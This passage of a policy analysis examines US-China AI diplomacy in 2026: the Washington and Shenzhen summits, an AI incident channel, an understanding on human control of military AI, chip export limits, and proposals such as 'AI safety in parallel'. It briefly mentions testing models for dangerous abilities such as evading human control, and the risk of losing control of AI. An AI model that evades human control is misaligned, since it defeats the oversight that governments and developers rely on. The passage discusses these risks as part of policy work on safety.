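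American officials rejected a pause before the September talks began. On 8 September Bessent said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Five days later, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Trump favoured "guardrails" but dismissed warnings about AI as the work of "very negative forces". He had also called fears of an existential threat a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

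Amodei's proposal was no more welcome in Beijing, where a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and state media treated the proposal as an attempt to give America the advantage. Each government therefore suspected that talk of slowing down was a trick to help the other.

China's state broadcaster was more open to a narrower agreement. In a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms for the talks, it asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and technological competition. It also wanted the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. Though not a formal offer, the post went further than an exchange of views by mentioning joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

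### The Washington summit

Trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks in 2026. Fudan University researchers thought this made sense because the trade teams met often and had a stable relationship, but they expected the discussion to lean towards trade and export controls. In September the two sides discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for emergencies.

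Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published nearly identical commitments on AI, with a few differences in wording:

| Commitment | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

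The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. Trump uses the term for all AI, so the American title does not commit either side to discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

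Neither text mentions safety standards for new models, limits on what companies may build, or slowing AI development. Three days after the visit, Guo said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the two countries would share their methods for testing advanced models before release and would warn each other promptly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list testing before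 release or human authority over important decisions, both of which Bessent expected to discuss.

As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning. A country that reports an incident also reveals a weakness in its models, so without an agreed threshold for reporting, officials may be tempted to keep quiet. The other government may then mistake a malfunction for an attack.

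### Shenzhen and the chip limits

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen three days later. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but had not gone into how to define it.

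Bessent described the most specific commitment in an interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first standard would cover a small drone choosing a target, while the second would let each government decide what counts as major. Later in the interview Bessent again referred only to major operations, so the second, narrower standard is probably closer to what the presidents discussed.

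Even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It might also slow an army in battle, because human approval takes time. But by 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and defended the new chip limits. He evidently saw no contradiction between making agreements on AI safety and trying to win the race, as long as the agreements did not affect who was ahead.

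The timing of the chip limits is weaker evidence of the race frame's influence than it may seem. Washington was also dealing with spying allegations connected to Nvidia, which may have affected when the Commerce Department acted. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the limits, and the presidents reached a modest understanding. They might have agreed on more without the limits, though nobody can tell from the public record.

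### Why neither side agreed to slow down

One explanation for this record is that governments that see AI development as a race cooperate only in ways that don't slow it down. A hotline, an exchange of testing methods and a promise about military decisions all leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they can. Trump and Bessent gave the race as their reason for rejecting a slowdown.

But the Trump administration accepted some delays at home. According to the Center for American Progress, it had in effect created a secret licensing system for frontier models. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open models were exempt, so the administration restricted American companies more tightly than their Chinese competitors, which it would not have done if it simply refused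 to give up speed. The measures are only a partial exception, because they delayed the release of models and not necessarily their development. Still, they show that officials would accept some commercial cost when a danger seemed immediate.

The think tank also proposed five results for the September meetings, which make it possible to check whether the governments accepted everything that cost no speed:

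| Proposal | Effect on the speed of development | What the September texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency channel | None | A channel for AI incidents |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None at first, but it could justify later limits | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing | None at first, but it would discuss slowing down | A general dialogue on risks and benefits |
| A declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | Little or none | Nothing |
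| A statement by both presidents on losing control of AI | None | Only a general reference to risks |

The governments adopted only the emergency channel in full. The public statement on losing control would not have slowed AI development, and sharing safety research would have slowed it very little, so concern about speed can't fully explain why the governments didn't fully adopt these proposals. They also had little time, since the report appeared only weeks before the summit.

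Defenders of the race explanation could reply that governments avoid anything that might weaken their competitive position, even if it would not slow them down. For example, research on controlling AI might also help a rival build more capable systems, and a shared definition of a threat might later oblige a country to stop. This version fits the evidence better, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary distrust, which would produce the same caution even if nobody called the contest a race.

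There is a strong case that distrust is the main obstacle. A country can count a rival's missile silos from space, but to check how the rival's companies train AI, it may need access to their data, code and model weights. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear American inspectors would use this access to gather intelligence. Without inspections, however, promises would be hard to enforce. Chinese analysts also doubt that an American commitment would survive a change of president or opposition in Congress. In formal models of AI races, mutual restraint is also harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress.

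China has a further reason to be wary, because a pause by both countries would preserve America's lead. Some Chinese observers told Geopolitechs that the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. They would probably have distrusted an American proposal to slow down even if American politicians had never used the word "race".

The same logic makes Trump's answer puzzling. If he wanted to keep America ahead, a pause that both countries could verify would have suited him. His answer makes more sense if he took "slow down" to mean slowing down alone, and the reporter's question about the industry could reasonably be heard that way. The race frame may have contributed to that reading, because a runner who slows down alone loses ground, and people don't usually think of competing runners as agreeing to slow down together.

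Distrust also doesn't fully explain how American officials responded. Bessent said that China would refuse a pause, not that a pause would be too hard to verify. The Center for American Progress urged the administration to ask Beijing directly, but public accounts of the September talks don't show that anyone did. Given Guo's reaction, Bessent was probably right about a general pause. He had less reason to be confident that China would refuse limits on a few dangerous capabilities, since its state broadcaster had raised such limits itself.

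Distrust, poor verification and Chinese reluctance were probably enough to prevent an agreement to slow down. Calling AI development a race seems to have made American officials quicker to dismiss the idea and less interested in whether a narrower agreement was possible. The idea still reached public debate, because AI companies, their employees and reporters all raised it with the government. Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon landing with the Soviet Union also met resistance after people had openly considered it.

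The race framing and distrust may also reinforce each other. Chinese analysts told Geopolitechs that American safety proposals are hard to believe while Washington treats AI as a contest that only one country can win. Xiao asks both governments to moderate such talk for the same reason. But Washington was also restricting chips, which could have caused distrust even without the rhetoric.

### Cooperation between rivals

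Several proposals accept that the rivalry will continue. The best developed is "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) recommends in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two governments would also share information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading human control. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and thinks they are probably out of reach for now.

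Learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan would accept some of that risk, arguing that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If sharing a technique was too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

Sheehan's proposal does not rely on trust. American officials couldn't just believe a Chinese claim to be testing for some risk, but a detailed conversation would often show whether their counterparts had thought seriously about it. That could stop each side from assuming that the other had abandoned safety. This might help because players can become more careful when they expect the other to be careful, as the games in which a name changed people's expectations suggest. But a government might also learn that its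 rival understands the danger and is racing anyway.

Sheehan also warns against loosening chip export controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He doubts that China would test its models properly if it agreed to do so only to get looser controls. Such a deal could be hard to avoid when trade negotiators run the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University worries instead that the United States will design the rules alone and expect China to comply. She wants both countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms.

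Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used the race metaphor to argue for caution. He proposed a "race to the top" on safety and advised both countries to "check brakes before setting off". His remarks did not commit China to anything, and the official announcement after the summit gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

Xiao's suggestions are more practical. She would have both countries start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a full crisis system. She also proposes a joint technical group that meets regularly to compare tests and agree on how to classify incidents. That would help fill in the details missing from the September agreement without requiring either country to reveal its models' weights.

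Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is close to this, but it would not require anyone to use them. A shared minimum testing requirement would delay some releases in both countries, so it would be a larger commitment than anything they announced in 2026.
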